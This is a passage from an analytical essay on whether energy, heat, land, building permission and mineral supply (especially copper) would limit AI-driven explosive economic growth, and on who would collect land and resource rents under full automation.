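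These figures are for energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in fuel. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that solar and wind power are safe in this respect because they only redirect heat that was already arriving. This is mostly right for wind, but solar panels are often darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb light that would have gone back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that this extra heat is at most 30% of the power produced, but only for an ideal panel that turns all the light it absorbs into useful energy.

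Real panels can heat the Earth by absorbing more sunlight than the ground they cover. If Binder's film absorbs ten percentage points more than the ground, each square metre adds 20 watts of heat while delivering 40 watts of electricity. Covering all land with it would then heat the Earth about twice as much as greenhouse gases do now. The heating would be larger on bright desert sand and might vanish on dark forest. People could offset some of it by making other surfaces more reflective. Solar would still add much less heat than nuclear power, which gives off about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity, including the heat from using that electricity.

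### Whether output needs energy in proportion

The dates so far are based on energy use growing as fast as output, but historically it has grown more slowly. Balbi and Lingam's figures imply that world energy use has risen about 30-fold since 1800. Between 1964 and 2024 it grew by 2.14% a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, while world output grew by about 3%, so energy per unit of output fell by a little under 1% a year.

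How much efficiency improvements would help depends on what drives them. If efficiency improves by a little under 1% a year regardless of growth, it would add less than a year to the 22 years that solar power on land could sustain 30% growth. If it improves with growth, so that energy use always grows about 72% as fast as output, the 22 years would become 31. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since a fast-growing economy also does more research and replaces its equipment sooner. But an economy geared to reproduce itself would make far more metal and machinery than today's, and these take a lot of energy to produce.

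Some products are also much closer than others to their physical limits on energy efficiency. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires, and that decades of engineering have barely improved on this. Computing has much more room to improve. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient with the current kind of technology. They could then improve by a further factor of more than 10,000 before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

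*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that information technology cannot free growth from energy, because processing information has a thermodynamic cost. That is eventually true, but by Forethought's numbers, computing efficiency could double more than twenty times before reaching the limit. An economy that grew mainly by computing more efficiently could therefore keep growing for a long time on a fixed energy supply, unlike one that grew by making more steel.

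However, greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce energy use. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, modelled American electricity demand as the amount of AI computing multiplied by the energy per computation. With no efficiency gains, AI data centres would use about 830 billion kWh in 2050, around a tenth of the country's electricity. With efficiency doubling every 2.3 years until 2035, they would use implausibly little. If demand for computing rose more steeply with income, electricity use would be about 150% higher than without efficiency gains. Varying how strongly demand responded to price changed the result by no more than 5%. Explosive growth would raise incomes far faster than in any ordinary scenario, so demand would probably grow faster than efficiency.

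Zhu and Zhu expect the same outcome for a different reason. AI could save energy by running industry better, but an automated economy would use the saved energy to expand further. This fits an economy that reinvests most of its output, since power saved in one factory can run another. Greater efficiency would raise maximum output, but energy use would still grow to its limit.

Some forecasts assume that energy use rises in step with output. *The Rise of AI*, by the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American advocacy group, ties an extra $10 trillion of American output over a decade to extra energy use equal to about five billion barrels of oil. That is about 3 MJ per dollar, roughly the present American average, so the estimate allows for almost no improvement in energy efficiency.

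### Nuclear power and space

Nuclear power would ease the shortage of land but not the problem of heat. Binder thinks fission plants, like his solar design, could in principle take only days or weeks to generate as much energy as was used to build them, but each is a large project that takes a long time. The uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith count would supply the world for only about nine years at present rates of use, although reactors that breed new fuel could make it last many times longer.

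In December 2022 an American national laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers put into the fuel, though the lasers drew far more from the grid. The experiment burned deuterium with tritium, which barely exists in nature. Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for the oceans is based on reactors that run on deuterium alone, which is harder. Companies are now trying to build commercial fusion plants, which Binder expects to take even longer to build than fission plants.

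The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so collecting it in space would allow another 31 doublings. But all the power sent down from orbit would add to the Earth's heat, as Balbi and Lingam point out, so an economy that used much of this energy would have to put its factories and computers in space as well.

Orbital data centres are hard to cool because a vacuum is an excellent insulator, so they can lose heat only by radiating it. Zhu and Zhu in effect make this point against plans, mentioned by Nachtrieb and Smith, that count on free cooling from the vacuum. At room temperature, a flat panel radiating from both sides sheds about 900 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt of computing needs more than a square kilometre of radiator. Rocket launches also release heat on Earth, so each data centre would have to run long enough to offset the heat from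 its own launch.

So far, Nachtrieb and Smith can point only to very large rockets, company plans and SpaceX's application to American regulators to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, which may influence their view that collecting solar energy in space is the obvious next step. The timing would be demanding even with good technology. If energy use doubled every year and solar panels filled the land in the ninth year, orbital industry would have to add another 6,000 TW within twelve months to achieve the next doubling.

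## Land: area, location and permission to build

Solar panels could fill the land in about nine years only if people agreed to give it up. People already live on it, farm it or enjoy it, and they pay for it for reasons that have little to do with sunlight. "Land" covers three things that can run short: area (surface that catches the sun), location (nearness to people, power or networks) and permission (the legal right to build). Better panels get more power from the same area and new cables can create good locations, but permission depends on voters and officials.

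### How much area solar power needs

A solar farm today delivers about 10 watts per square metre of its site, averaged over the year. Commercial panels convert about a fifth of the sunlight they receive, and on a sunny site they deliver 32 watts per square metre of panel after losses. But the panels cover only about a third of the site, because the rows would otherwise shade each other. Binder's plastic film would cover the whole site and deliver 40 watts per square metre.

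Deserts cover a third of all land, or about 50 million square kilometres, according to researcher Carl Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. That figure probably includes Antarctica and other cold deserts with weak sunlight. Hot and temperate deserts cover roughly 20 million square kilometres, pasture about 32 million and cropland about 16 million. The table uses these round figures and world energy use of 18 terawatts.

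| Energy supplied | Watts per square metre | Land needed, million km² | Share of desert | Share of pasture | Share of cropland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's use | 10 | 1.8 | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| Ten times today's | 10 | 18 | 90% | 56% | 113% |
| A hundred times today's | 10 | 180 | 900% | 563% | 1,125% |
| Today's use | 40 | 0.45 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Ten times today's | 40 | 4.5 | 23% | 14% | 28% |
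| A hundred times today's | 40 | 45 | 225% | 141% | 281% |

Supplying the energy the world uses today from ordinary solar farms would take slightly more than the 1.5 million square kilometres that Erdil and Besiroglu count as built-up. Supplying a hundred times as much energy would take more than all the land on Earth. With the film, that hundredfold supply would take all the desert and nearly four-fifths of the pasture.

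Deserts alone could hold enough panels to supply about 11 times present energy use with ordinary solar farms, or about 44 times with the film, before panels started to displace farming. If energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, the deserts would be full after about nine years with ordinary solar farms and a little over fourteen with the film.

Competition for land would start sooner, because most deserts are far from the people and factories that use power, and long power lines lengthen the energy payback time. Developers already put solar farms on cropland because it is flat, sunny and close to the grid.

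If automation made solar panels cheap enough to build and install, solar farms would outbid farmers for land. A hectare of solar farm produces about 880 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $26,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour, while a hectare of wheat brings in perhaps $1,000. Most of the $26,000 now pays for the panels and their installation. If these became so cheap that even a twentieth of the revenue was left for the landowner, the rent would exceed the value of the whole wheat crop. As in Ricardo's theory, cheap desert sites would hold this rent down at first, and it would rise as they filled up. Food would then become expensive even though energy was plentiful, which would be a serious problem for anyone without an income.

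Floating solar panels could get around the shortage of land. Shulman mentions one estimate that floating systems on inland water cost roughly 10% to 15% more than those on land. Panels on the ocean would take no farmland, but rough water and distance would raise the cost further.

Food could also use much less land. Eight billion people eat about one terawatt of food energy, which farms and pasture supply from 48 million square kilometres. That is about 0.02 watts per square metre, and a solar farm delivers nearly 500 times as much. Farming yields so little partly because even the most efficient plants convert only 3% to 6% of sunlight at their peak, according to Reflective Disequilibrium, and most fields are bare or half-grown for much of the year. If factories could turn a tenth of their electricity into edible food, a million square kilometres of solar farms could feed everyone. The food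 would cost far more than it does now, and people might not want to eat it. Still, the calculation suggests that a shortage of area would threaten food supplies mainly during a fast transition.

### Whether city land would keep its value

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare the median American house, which costs $411,000, with pasture in Montana, which costs about $920 an acre. The price of the house would buy over 400 acres of pasture, far more land than the house sits on, so buyers must be paying for the building and its nearness to other people. Trammell and Patel argue that both will matter less and less, because old houses wear out and play no part in making robots, and firms that need no workers have no reason to be near people.

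This seems right for land whose value comes from jobs, but people also pay to live near each other for other reasons. Suppose a flat in a large city rents for $2,000 a month more than the same flat in a small town. Tenants pay $1,500 of this for access to better jobs and $500 to be near friends, restaurants and theatres. Full automation would remove the reason to pay the $1,500. If the tenants' incomes rose fivefold from other sources, and they spent the same fraction on being near friends, restaurants and theatres, the $500 would become $2,500 and the site would be worth more than before. If they lost their wages and had no other income, the site's value would collapse.

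The claim that city land will keep its value depends mostly on who receives the income in an automated economy. Manhattan rents fell sharply when offices closed in 2020 but had passed their old level by 2022, even though many people still worked from home for part of the week. That is some evidence that people pay for more than a short commute, although most of those tenants still had jobs in the city. Trammell also notes that a large group of people would find it hard to coordinate a move. Someone who likes the city because their friends live there won't want to leave first, so land values might hold up for years after the jobs had gone, though land in an average suburb has less protection.

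Trammell expects that very rich people might bid up the price of the finest beach in the world while ignoring the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City. Engineers can build artificial islands with good beaches, but only one beach can be the best, so its price depends on how much the richest bidders own.

A high price for beaches would not stop anyone from building a factory, but it could lower measured growth, because statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. If a third of all spending went on places that nobody can copy, the output of everything else would have to grow 45% a year for total output to grow 30%. Measured growth could therefore be limited even while people were getting more of everything except those places.

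Location matters for machines too, but for different reasons. *Texas Is Becoming A Hotspot For AI Data Centers* (Corbett, 2026) attributes the state's appeal to its power costs, fibre-optic connections and lower risk of natural disasters. People can build power stations and lay fibre almost anywhere, so a site that is valuable because it already has them earns only a quasi-rent, which should fade as the networks spread.

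The same change could make cheap land much more valuable. Solar panels covering the 400-odd acres of Montana pasture would yield about 14 megawatts, allowing for the weaker sun, or enough for some 12,000 American homes. A landowner who charged solar companies $1 per megawatt-hour would collect about $280 a year on an acre that now sells for $920. So pasture could rise to several times its current value before rent made up a noticeable part of the price of power.

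### Permission to build

Landowners usually need permission to build. In the United States, most towns and counties divide their territory into zones and list what each zone allows. A developer who wants to put a data centre on land zoned for farming has to ask the council to rezone it, and the council normally holds a public hearing before deciding. In Britain, most new buildings need planning permission, which is decided case by case. Environmental reviews and grid connections can require further approvals, and a council can declare a moratorium, which suspends applications while it writes new rules.

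Local consent matters because the benefits and burdens of a large project fall on different people. Customers all over the world use a data centre, while the neighbours get the noise. Unlike adding land area, granting permission takes almost no resources, and a council can approve twice as much building in a single meeting. But robots cannot grant permission, and it doesn't get easier to obtain as technology improves.

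Data centres became the main test of this in 2026. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, a town of about 12,000 people, held what appears to have been the first referendum on them in an American town (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*). On 3 November, 41 local data-centre measures were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

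The industry lost nearly all of these measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports only one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four places in the state, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which rules out the large sites that AI companies want. Five others banned data centres entirely. One Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the votes, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

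*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed the projects, and that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) gives a slightly different count, citing an early Ballotpedia tally in which voters backed a ban or pause in 38 of the 41.

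Opponents of data centres cite higher electricity bills, air pollution, noise, strain on the local grid, and the water and land that the sites use. *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults in which 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, including 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Half thought data centres were mostly bad for household energy costs.

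These votes cover a small part of the country. American local governments have passed more than 300 bans and moratoriums on data centers since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so fewer than 1% have acted. State governments could restrict building over much larger areas. The opinion piece *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses, and that the incoming governor of Texas urged her predecessor to impose one until the legislature could pass restrictions.

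Public opinion on data centres may change. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) reports that a year earlier most Americans had no interest in them, and those with a view were evenly split. Some communities paused projects to negotiate better terms, so their refusal is partly a bargaining position. A large AI site can cost $40 billion including its chips. One per cent of that, shared among a town the size of Port Washington, would be about $33,000 per resident. Developers more often promise jobs and property tax revenue, which may be less persuasive.

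Permission to build can be hard to get even on land that nobody lives on. *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026) reports that a US Geological Survey study identified an area nearly the size of Montana that may suit data centres. Ordinary solar farms on that much land would supply about a fifth of the energy the world uses. But a dozen Democrats in Congress want to limit or ban data centres on public land. News From The States, in *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back to square one* (2026), reports that in October a federal appeals board rejected the approval of what would have been the first commercial data centre on public land, because the project needs its own environmental review.

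### Whether competition would undo the limits

A company that one town refuses can try the next. Firms may also go abroad, and Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests Latin America. Full automation would make moving easier, because a factory that needs no workers can be built where there is no workforce. Trammell makes this argument about taxes, and it also applies to building bans. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns from both in one of them. That country would have twice as much capital as the other in a little over eight years at a 5% return, and in less than a year at a 100% return. A country that refused to build would fall behind very quickly, and might fear for its security as well as its income.

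Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers as a precedent for AI regulation. The bans were meant to keep industrial technology in the country, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect attempts to regulate AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

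Building bans are easier to enforce than export bans, because nobody can build a solar farm in secret. Housing also gives less reason for optimism, since many of the richest cities have restricted new homes for decades even though they compete for residents and employers. Reason reports that state governments have recently had some success in overriding local limits on housing, but are joining the crackdown on data centres. The federal government could still override state and local restrictions, as it did in 1996 when it limited local control over phone masts.

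Competition between towns to host projects works best while the economy needs only a few sites, because nine refusals do little harm if a tenth town says yes and has room. An economy a hundred times larger would need a large part of the Earth's surface, and the willing places would fill up. Even then, the loss would be limited. If nine-tenths of the land were closed to solar panels, energy supply could grow to only a tenth of its maximum, a loss of 3.3 doublings. That is about nine of the 22 years for which Binder's film could sustain 30% growth.

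Slow approvals might limit growth more than refusals do. If approval takes five years and the amount of new building doubles every year, this year's applications must cover 32 times the area where builders are starting work now. If new building grows 30% a year, they must cover 3.7 times that area. Waiting for approval ties up little capital, unlike a half-finished factory, so developers could in principle apply early. But they would have to know years ahead what they wanted to build, and councils would have to hear far more cases. AI could prepare and check the paperwork, though residents would still need time to attend hearings and make up their minds.

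### An Earth with twice the surface

If the Earth suddenly had twice as much land and sunlight but the same amount of oil, copper and other minerals, growth today would hardly change. Farmland rents are roughly 1% of world income, so doubling farmland would raise output once by about 0.7%, or around three months of ordinary growth. City land rents are a larger share, but adding empty land far away would not bring people closer together.

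The answer would be different if the Earth had always been that size. In a farming economy where land rents were 30% of income, doubling the land would have made people about 23% richer at first, and then the population would have grown to fill the new fields. More people would have had more ideas, so growth would probably have accelerated earlier.

The additional land would matter more under full automation than it does today, but still not very much. In the model where machines do the research, doubling a fixed factor with a 10% share raises the growth rate by about 7%, for example from 30% a year to 32%. The additional land would also allow one more doubling of energy supply, enough for less than three years of explosive growth.

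The biggest immediate benefit of the new land might be that nobody lived there, so companies could build without neighbours objecting, at least until people moved in. They would still need metal for the panels, cables and machines, and there would be no more of it in the ground than there is now.

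## Minerals: depletion, ore grades and substitutes

Metal survives use, so nearly all the copper ever mined is still in wires, pipes and machines. But recycling cannot supply growth, so an economy that doubled would have to mine about as much copper as had ever been mined before.

### Why "years left" is a poor measure of scarcity

People often judge a metal's scarcity by dividing its reserves by yearly output. The US Geological Survey summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and mine output at 23 million tonnes a year, which gives 43 years.

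Reserves are only a small part of the copper in the ground. USGS (2026) defines a resource as a mineral concentration that miners can extract profitably now or might be able to in future. Reserves are the part they could extract profitably today. Companies have little reason to pay for drilling decades before they need the ore, so USGS compares reserves to a working inventory. In 1970 the world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves. Miners have produced about 712 million tonnes since then, yet reserves are now 3.5 times as large.

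Flanagan gives 1.5 billion tonnes of identified copper resources and another 3.5 billion that geologists expect to exist but have not found. Together they would last about 220 years at today's output. Copper's crustal abundance, its average share of the Earth's crust, is 58 parts per million, according to 911Metallurgist's *Copper Resources and Technology* (2016). At that concentration, the continents hold enough copper for some 50 million years at today's output.

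The cost of the next tonne matters more for growth than any of these figures, and none of them measures it. The increase in reserves since 1970 is only mildly reassuring, because it took more than fifty years of prospecting and an explosive economy would need the same increase within a few years.

### What poorer ore costs

The grade of an ore is the share of it that is metal. At a grade of 0.5%, a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore, and at 0.25% it takes 400. *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979) describes a typical open pit where miners also move 2.5 tonnes of waste rock for every tonne of ore. A mill then crushes the ore and separates the copper minerals into a concentrate of about 30% copper. Smelting this concentrate takes the same energy whatever the original grade, so halving the grade doubles the cost of mining and milling but less than doubles the total cost of the metal.

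In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal rises in inverse proportion to the ore grade, so halving the grade doubles the capital needed. He places this assumption between the results of two studies. One covers 34 metals and implies that halving the grade raises total energy use, including smelting, by about half. The other covers only mining and milling and finds a steeper rise than Binder assumes, because miners must grind poor ore more finely.

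Average copper grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. By Binder's rule alone, mining costs should have quadrupled, yet Hassler and colleagues found no lasting upward trend in the price of copper. Bigger machines and better methods evidently offset the effect of falling grades, but over more than a century.

### Skinner's barrier

Brian Skinner, a geologist at Yale, argued that this gradual decline would end abruptly. In an ore, copper forms its own minerals, usually sulphides, and a mill can separate their grains from the rest of the rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals such as mica, where another metal would normally be. Grinding cannot free them, so a plant would have to break down the whole mineral chemically. Skinner put the lowest grade of sulphide ore at about 0.1% and thought that large bodies of ordinary rock always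 contain less than that. He called the gap between these grades the mineralogical barrier.

Skinner estimated that producing a kilogram of copper takes about 120 megajoules (MJ) from 0.7% sulphide ore and 580 MJ from 0.1% ore. From ordinary rock containing 0.01% copper, it would take about 56,000 MJ, about a hundred times as much as from the 0.1% ore. Supplying today's 23 million tonnes a year from such rock would take about twice the world's current total energy use. Skinner based the figure for ordinary rock on the energy needed to extract aluminium from clay, and he called it optimistic.

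Geologists have not confirmed that the barrier exists. Skinner's theory implies that copper's distribution has two peaks, one at ore grades and one at the grade of ordinary rock, with little in between. The alternative is a smooth curve with one peak. Auping (2014), in *Modelling the Skinner Thesis*, reports that Michael Gerst could not determine which is right in a 2008 analysis of mining data. Auping then simulated both under sixteen demand scenarios and found that ore grades fell more slowly with two peaks, presumably because more of the copper would then be in good ore. So if Skinner was right, costs might rise less at first and then much more sharply.

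### Copper in a growing economy

Binder's appendix applies all this to copper. It assumes that copper in use grows at the same rate as the economy, and it leaves out better mining technology, seabed nodules and substitutes. Binder says he wrote the appendix with heavy AI assistance and that it is less polished than his main text. The table gives his estimates, with the copper totals worked out from his starting figure of 800 million tonnes.

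| Size of economy | Copper mined in total, million tonnes | Still to mine, million tonnes | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0 | 0.5% (average) | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Ordinary milling stops working well at about 0.2%, so the last row is doubtful, and Binder says smooth extrapolation probably breaks down there. Flanagan's figures make it more doubtful, because a tenfold economy would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, while known and undiscovered resources together total about 5 billion. If copper use stayed in fixed proportion to output, the economy could grow only about sevenfold before it had used every tonne, which would take less than eight years at 30% a year.

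So copper would be a tight limit on growth if nothing could replace it.

### Aluminium as a substitute

Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness of wire but is only a third as dense. An aluminium wire therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times larger and heavier, which would be a drawback in a robot's arm but would hardly matter in a substation.

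Aluminium is expensive mainly because smelting it takes about 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a tonne. Half a tonne replaces a tonne of copper, so the electricity would cost about $225 at $30 per MWh, while a tonne of copper sold for about $9,700 in 2025. Aluminium has other costs, and its joints need more care because the surface oxidises, but the size of the gap suggests that expensive copper would push most wiring towards aluminium. Flanagan also lists plastic as a substitute for copper in water pipes, and optical fibre in telecommunications.

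Aluminium, which makes up 8% of the crust, also has no barrier of Skinner's kind. Skinner cites an estimate that extracting aluminium oxide from ordinary clay takes about 100 MJ per kilogram of metal. Even with smelting added, aluminium from clay would take roughly as much energy per kilogram as copper from today's ore.

### Plentiful metals and awkward ones

Iron is nearly as plentiful as aluminium. The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst, so even a tenfold economy would not have to mine much poorer ore. Binder's estimates of mining capital per tonne, relative to today, differ widely between metals:

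| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Dysprosium is one of the rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals that occur together in fixed proportions. It makes up 2% to 4% of strong magnets made for high temperatures. The world has over 230 years of rare earth reserves at present output, but little of that is dysprosium, and most of the supply comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. To get much more of it, miners would have to mine and process 50 to 100 times its weight in surplus rare earths. USGS notes that substitutes for rare earths are generally less effective. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the strong magnets.

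Iridium is rarer still, with 7 to 8 tonnes mined a year. One type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt, so a year's output would be enough for only about 19 gigawatts of capacity. Alkaline electrolysers need no iridium.

Some metals are mined almost entirely as by-products of other metals. Most cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, so a higher cobalt price does little to increase its supply. This matters when demand for the by-product grows faster than demand for the metals it is mined with, as it might for dysprosium if robots used far more magnets than today's machines do. If the whole economy expanded together, the copper and nickel mines would expand too and produce more cobalt.

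Nodules on the deep seabed could add to the supply of a few metals. Binder cites estimates that the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific, holds 270 million tonnes of nickel, about twice the reserves on land, and 50 million tonnes of cobalt, about five times the reserves on land. The estimates also include 230 million tonnes of copper, but that is only ten years' output. On Skinner's figures, copper from nodules would take about as much energy as copper from 0.1% sulphide ore, though the same energy would also yield the other metals. Nobody had begun commercial mining there by 2025, and Binder thinks this is mostly because the international rules are unfinished.

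### Metals for solar power

Binder also calculated how much of each element his plastic-film solar system would need at four sizes. The first would produce about as much energy as the world now uses, and the last would cover all land. The figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | unknown |
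| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | unknown |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 |

Today's reserves of caesium and iodine, which go into the light-absorbing layers, would run out at 60 to 70 TW, less than four times present energy use. Iodine is available from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium would be harder to find, although Binder expects designs without it to be possible.

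He says that copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land, but that assumes miners find all the undiscovered copper. Identified resources alone would run out at about 1,700 TW. Nickel would run out sooner, at around 1,350 TW, unless the resource estimate grows or miners turn to nodules. The system lasts only a year, so these amounts would be enough only if machines recovered nearly all the metal from worn-out parts. If 5% of the copper were lost each year at 1,000 TW, replacing it would take 44 million tonnes of new copper annually, almost twice what the world mines now.

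The rest of the economy would need much more metal than the solar panels would. At 1,000 TW, an economy that used copper as today's does would need over 40 billion tonnes of it, compared with less than one billion for the solar power system. Growth on that scale therefore depends on replacing copper nearly everywhere.

### How much this slows growth

Binder put his mining costs into the input-output model that gave a maximum self-reproduction rate of 0.79 a year. He used two to three times today's capital for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about one and a half times for iron and other ores. This lowered the maximum rate by about 0.02, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly eight days. He thinks even this overstates the effect, because the model does not let factories switch materials.

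The effect is small because mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain behind new capital. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much capital to mine, the rate would still be 0.75.

Crossing Skinner's barrier could prevent explosive growth. Extending the regular pattern in Binder's results gives a growth rate of about 0.63 if those four metals cost a hundred times as much to mine, and about 0.22 if they cost a thousand times as much. The second rate is below the threshold for explosive growth, even with everything reinvested. Binder's low estimate therefore depends on aluminium and other substitutes replacing copper before miners reach ordinary rock.

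### The objection about one essential gram

Skinner called metals "the enzymes of industry", because machines need small amounts of many different ones. A model that measures inputs in dollars gives such a metal almost no weight, yet a factory that cannot get it may have to stop. *The AI race is really an electro-industrial race* (2025), an episode of the podcast Open Circuit, makes this point about the minerals whose export China has restricted, of which the United States imports only hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. Baqaee and Farhi argue on theoretical grounds that production can depend heavily on an input that makes up a small share of costs.

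But manufacturers can bear a high price for a material they need very little of. Suppose a $30,000 robot contains 60 grams of dysprosium at $300 a kilogram, or $18 worth. If the price rose a hundredfold, the robot would cost about 6% more. At that price it would be profitable to process a lot of unwanted rare earths for their dysprosium, and to redesign the motors.

The objection that scarce metals would limit explosive growth is weak when more of the metal can be extracted at a high price, or when a substitute exists, even a worse one. Every scarce metal that Binder examined meets at least one of these conditions. However, he did not examine gold, silver or tungsten in the same way, and a single metal that meets neither condition would be enough to cause serious trouble. The objection is also much stronger over short periods, because new mines take time to open however high the price.

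### How long new mines take

Vespignani and Smyth (2024) cite an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that some critical minerals take as long as 12.5 years to go from exploration to production. *Acid test* (2026) reports a 2026 IEA figure for copper of about 17 years from discovery to production. If the economy grew 30% a year, it would be nearly 90 times as large by the time a copper deposit discovered today began producing 17 years later.

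The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035* reports that miners found 14 copper deposits in the past decade, compared with 225 in the previous 23 years. Analysts expect mine output to peak at about 24 million tonnes around 2028 and to fall below 19 million by 2035. Some of the drop in discoveries may be because it takes years of drilling to show that a find is large.

Present output adds less than 3% a year to the 800 million tonnes of copper in use. Raising that stock by 30% in one year would take 240 million tonnes, ten times what the world now mines annually. Putting new copper into machines instead of houses would help somewhat, as would recycling, which already provides about 30% of American supply, according to Flanagan. Even so, copper would probably hold back the first years of an industrial explosion. Binder's 0.02 does not include this effect because it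 applies to an economy whose mines have already expanded.

Money is not the main obstacle to mining more minerals. IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* estimates that mining needs around $500 billion of new investment by 2040 under governments' stated policies. That is about $35 billion a year, less than the cost of one large AI data centre. Processing can also cause delays. The IEA describes sulphuric acid, which plants use to process copper, lithium and rare earths, as an important bottleneck, but factories can make more of it.

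AI and robots could speed up surveying, drilling, engineering studies and construction, but they could do less about permits and lawsuits. *Acid test* reports that the IEA leaves the Resolution copper project in the United States out of its supply forecasts because of legal proceedings. Companies can often expand an existing mine sooner than open a new one. The capital cost of expansion has risen 65% since 2020, but an automated economy could easily afford it.

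## Who would receive the rents

Owners of working copper mines can charge more for their metal while new mines wait for permits and court rulings. Ownership matters little to most people today because they live mainly on wages. Under full automation, wages would be a small part of income, and economists disagree about who would collect the rest.

### Land and energy as the last scarce inputs

Korinek (2021), in slides on the economics of AI, gives an answer close to Ricardo's. If output rises while wages fall, someone must receive a windfall, and it goes to the owners of the inputs that machines need but cannot replace. In the short run these inputs are skilled labor and existing capital. In the long run they are mainly land and energy.

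Korinek developed this argument with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Their basic model has only capital and labour, and a machine that can do a worker's job counts as one more worker. Suppose 100 workers earn $30 an hour each and produce $4,500 an hour using existing buildings and equipment. The owners of the buildings and equipment receive the remaining $1,500. One extra machine raises output by about $30, which goes to the machine's owner. But because labour is now slightly more plentiful, each worker's hourly wage falls by 10 cents, assuming a Cobb-Douglas production function. Together the workers lose $10 an hour, and the owners of the buildings and equipment gain that $10 without doing anything.

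Firms would respond by building more capital for the machines to work with. If they can build everything that production needs, the wage eventually returns to $30. Workers' share of income still falls towards zero, because machines eventually outnumber them, but nobody is poorer than before. If production also needs land, wages fall and stay low, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, and landowners receive the gains.

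People can also lose as consumers if higher rents outweigh their savings on other things. Suppose a worker earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,000 on rent and $2,000 on everything else. If automation halves the price of everything else while competition for sites doubles the rent, the same housing and goods still cost $3,000. If the rent triples, they cost $4,000 and the worker is worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this particularly in cities, where rich owners may take the central homes and leave workers with longer commutes.

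Competition would also hold the wage down to the cost of using a machine, which Korinek warns could be less than a person needs to live on. Binder's $30,000 robot does the work of about four people. If interest is 5% and the robot loses a tenth of its value each year, it costs $4,500 a year, or $1,125 for each worker it replaces, not counting electricity and computing. At 35% interest, it would cost $3,375 per worker, so high interest rates in a fast-growing economy might keep wages slightly higher.

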